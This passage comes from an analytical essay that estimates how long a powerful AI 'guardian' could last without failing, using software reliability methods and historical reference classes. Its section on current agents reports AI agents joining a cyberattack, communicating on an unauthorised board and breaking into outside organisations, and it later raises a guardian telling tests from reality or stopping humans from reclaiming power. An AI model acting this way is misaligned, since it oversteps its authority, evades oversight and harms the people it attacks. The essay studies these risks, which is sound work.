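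Most of the confidence in a very reliable system therefore has to come from what the assessor believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who can test for only a thousand hours, and wants even odds that the system will run for a million without failing, essentially has to hold that belief from the start. They found few good grounds for such a belief. One possible ground is the record of the method that produced the system. If ten products in a row have met the requirement, and the assessor began with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next one will is 11/12. Another possible ground is a mathematical proof, but a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Long experience can also mislead. American telephone switches reportedly kept within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until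 a large outage on 15 January 1990.

Conservative Bayesian inference, a newer method, lets the assessor state only the beliefs she can justify, such as how likely it is that the chance of failure lies below 1 in 10,000. Salako and Muhammad (2025) show in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* how to find the prior distribution that gives the worst forecast among all those that fit such beliefs. In one of their examples, an assessor who considers every failure probability equally likely needs 4,602 runs without failure before she can be 99% confident that the next 46 will also be free of failure. Under the worst prior that fits a rough outline of the same beliefs, she needs 46,861.

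Suppose an assessor using this method gives the guardian a 10% chance of having no faults, and so never failing, and makes no assumptions about the failure rate in the other 90%. Treating each year as one trial, the worst-case chance of lasting a million years is 10% at the start, 10.1% after 1,000 clean years and 10.7% after 10,000, so the forecast still depends almost entirely on the assessor's initial 10%. The worst prior gives the other 90% an annual failure chance of around 1 in 100,000, which is low enough for the guardian to get through the first millennia and high enough to end it long before a million years. Salako and Muhammad prove the general result that, as the period ahead grows, the worst-case forecast shrinks to the smallest chance, given the record, that the system is free of faults.

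That way of reasoning is deliberately harsh, and nobody has to adopt it, but it separates what the record supports from what the estimator assumed. The mixture's 46% after 1,000 years came mostly from the assumption that anything more durable than an empire would be as durable as a species.

### Many copies, one trial

If one guardian can't build up a record quickly enough, running many copies seems natural. Ten thousand copies running for a year give 10,000 copy-years. If the copies fail independently, a year without failures would put the hazard below 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three.

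Butler and Finelli examined a more favourable case, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, because the teams made similar mistakes. A hundred years of testing would have only about an 8% chance of showing a joint failure. The testers would probably conclude that the versions were independent and overrate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300.

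Experiments with less reliable programs give reason to expect joint failures. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. Butler and Finelli point out that such an experiment can refute independence but can never establish it for very reliable systems, because joint failures would be too rare to see. Littlewood and Strigini add that even teams with nothing in common would produce versions that fail together, because some inputs are hard for everyone.

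Copies of one guardian would share the same design, so anything that defeats one copy because of its design would defeat the rest. Running ten thousand copies for a year gives good evidence about random hardware faults, but much weaker evidence about dangers the copies share, such as a persuasive argument, a new weapon or a gradual change in society. For those dangers, the record covers only one year, because all the copies ran during the same year. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence in test results can have a significant effect on what an assessor may conclude.

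Simulation is a better way to speed up testing. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month, and can be tested on each in a tenth of a second, needs only 16 days of testing to reach the aircraft standard. Suppose a guardian makes one decision a year that could ruin it. Testers could split 3 million simulated decisions among 1,000 copies of the guardian, which would finish in about four months at one decision an hour each. A perfect score would put the hazard below 1 in a million a year.

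But that conclusion holds only if the testers draw the simulated decisions from the same distribution as the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini make this a condition of all such testing, and in 1993 they knew of no way to carry a reliability figure from one environment to another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), in its review of earlier conservative methods, describes the nearest thing to a remedy, an argument that the new situation is "no worse" than the old one. That argument may work for a car moved to a similar city. But nobody can sample the decisions of the next million years, and a system far more capable than its testers may be able to tell a simulated decision from a real one.

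### What current AI agents add

AI agents already have a record of departing from instructions. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. It also reported that the supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that three of its models had broken into outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

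These incidents don't give us a hazard rate. A list of incidents leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong. The agents were also much weaker than a guardian and were working on hacking tasks. And the 700 agents are closer to one case than to 700, since they took part in the same attack.

The incidents do bear on whether the guardian would follow its purpose at the start. An estimator can account for this by multiplying every class's survival probability by the same factor. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that the makers fail to instil the right purpose and that this ends in failure within a few years, the running example's chance of lasting 1,000 years falls from 31% to 25%, and its chance of lasting a million falls from 14% to 11%. The shape of the curve after those first few years doesn't change. Rule-breaking by agents in 2026 is very weak evidence about whether a guardian that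 had behaved well for 500 years would still do so after 5,000, because later failures would have other causes, such as slow drift or a new rival.

The factor also changes with time in a way the other hazards don't. Developers learn from incidents, so a figure based on the agents of 2026 may be too pessimistic for a guardian built much later. But the figure may be too optimistic if the guardian's developers are in a hurry.

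### Limits from outside

Humanity's survival gives a firmer limit. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) note that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of ending the species each year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At an annual rate of 1 in 87,000, the chance of survival would be 10%, so the true rate is probably below 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers this second limit to 1 in 870,000.

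A long history is evidence of low risk, even though any species that studies its own past will find that it survived. In a very dangerous world, the few species lucky enough to reach that point would have done so early, and would look back on a short history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this survivorship bias matters by treating the ability to study one's own past as a step that happens by chance. Even when they assumed that the step normally takes billions of years, the limits on the risk rose by less than a factor of two.

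The argument breaks down if the step takes a long and nearly fixed time, because then every observer sees a long history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because some communities in Africa had art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The limits also agree with other records, including the extinction rates of mammals and the lifespans of other human species.

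This anchor rules out a natural extinction hazard of 1 in 1,000 a year. If Stern's guess of a total hazard that size is right, nearly all of the danger must come from people. The running example's rate of 1 in a million for species is within the limits.

The anchor does not limit the risk from new dangers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply it only to risks that have stayed constant or declined, and they think human-made risks are probably greater. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even. If he was right, and one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times the paper's most cautious limit. A guardian's rivals and a possible change in its purpose are also new dangers. Some natural events are new dangers to a guardian too. Severe solar storms did little harm to people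 without electricity, so 200,000 years of human survival are no evidence that a guardian's power supply and computers would survive one.

Human organisations give a limit in the other direction. No known organisation has lasted more than a few thousand years, but that alone excludes very little, because large organisations have existed for only about 5,000 years. The fact that so few of the earliest ones remain is more informative. Suppose 1,000 organisations existed 4,000 years ago and none survives. The rule of three then puts the chance of lasting 4,000 years below 3 in 1,000, which means a hazard of at least 1 in 690 a year. The number 1,000 is a guess, but changing it has little effect. The limit is 1 in 1,140 with 100 organisations and 1 in 490 with 10,000.

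An estimator therefore can't give ordinary human organisations a hazard of 1 in 10,000. If they varied in durability, no more than a few in a thousand can have been as durable as species. These limits apply to a guardian only as far as it shares the organisations' weaknesses, so anyone who expects it to last much longer needs an argument about how it differs from them.

Physics sets the outermost limit on how long a guardian could last. *AGI and Lock-in* lists things that even an ideally stable institution could not overcome, including usable resources eventually running out and perhaps an alien civilisation that is already stronger. The Sun will also make life on Earth impossible in a few billion years, though an institution that had spread into space could survive that. The hypothesis that a guardian never fails is therefore false, but this does not affect the estimate for the first million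 years.

### How far to trust the classes

People can accept every one of these limits and still disagree about how much weight the reference classes can bear.

Some think the classes do constrain the estimate. Their best argument is that nobody can avoid making an estimate, because a person who hands power to a guardian, or refuses to, acts as if its chance of lasting were high or low, and that it is better to base the estimate on things that have lasted or failed than on a feeling. The classes also make extreme claims harder to defend. Anyone who is 99% sure that a guardian would last a million years has to give less than 1% of the weight to empires, the only class in the running example that held power over people.

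On this view, the decision depends on humanity's chances of survival with and without the guardian. Suppose the guardian would remove every other danger, its own failure would be fatal, and humanity alone would face Stern's hazard of 1 in 1,000 a year. In the running example, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 31% with the guardian and 37% without it. Over 10,000 years, the chances are 30% and 0.005%. Someone who trusts the reference classes that far ahead should hand over power permanently. But nearly all of the 30% comes from the weights on species and genes, and the 0.005% comes from assuming that humanity would never reduce its own risk.

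Others think that nothing constrains the estimate and that an honest estimator should report a range. They can point out that Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity even between two pieces of aircraft software, one for automatic landing and one for flight control. If engineers can't say how much evidence one provides about the other, nobody can say how much evidence an empire provides about a guardian. On this view, reporting a single figure such as 14% would claim knowledge that nobody has.

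The theory of imprecise probabilities formalizes this view. The estimator keeps the set of all probability distributions that fit what she is willing to assert, and reports the lowest and highest results. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the same kind of set but reports only the worst result. Höltgen also allows imprecise forecasts, with a weaker form of calibration that lets a decision-maker account for risk aversion.

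The defensible weights gave the guardian between an 11% and a 60% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Humanity alone has a 37% chance at Stern's hazard and 90% at a tenth of it, which was Ng's view. These ranges overlap, so the estimator needs a further rule to decide between the options. A common one is to choose the option with the better worst case. Over 1,000 years that rule rejects the guardian, since 11% is less than 37%. Over 10,000 years the worst cases are 10% with the guardian and 0.005% without it, so the same rule favors the guardian. Someone who believes that nothing constrains the estimate can't use these ranges, because her range for the guardian runs from 0 to 100%. Under the worst-case rule she would reject any guardian, however good.

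The evidence best supports the view that the reference classes constrain the estimate only for the first few centuries. States and empires left records over that span, and the first-century results hardly depend on disputed choices. The three ways of combining the rates gave estimates between 63% and 74%, and the defensible weights gave estimates between 67% and 85%. By a million years, the estimate depends entirely on the most durable classes, and no guardian's record could show soon enough to be useful whether its failure rate is closer to that of species or of genes.

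Even the first century is less certain than those figures suggest, because they all use the same three classes. If the estimator moves 0.20 of the weight from empires to listed firms, which fail at 1 in 17 a year, the chance of lasting a century falls from 74% to 62%. Adding the 20% risk of early failure lowers it to about 49%. The records therefore limit the chance of lasting a century to roughly 50% to 83%, which is still a much narrower range than any available for lasting a million years.

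Someone who takes this view has no basis for a permanent transfer of power, because the case for one depends on periods longer than any record covers. Over a single century, the running example favours the guardian only if humanity's own hazard is above about 1 in 340 a year, nearly three times Stern's figure. If people believe the danger is that great, they could appoint a guardian for a fixed term, say 30 years, and then decide again. The first term would probably teach them little about the guardian's durability, because 30 years without failure lower the weight of empires only from 0.70 to 0.67. They would also need to be able to take the power back at the end of the term, and a guardian strong enough to hold off every rival might be able to stop them.
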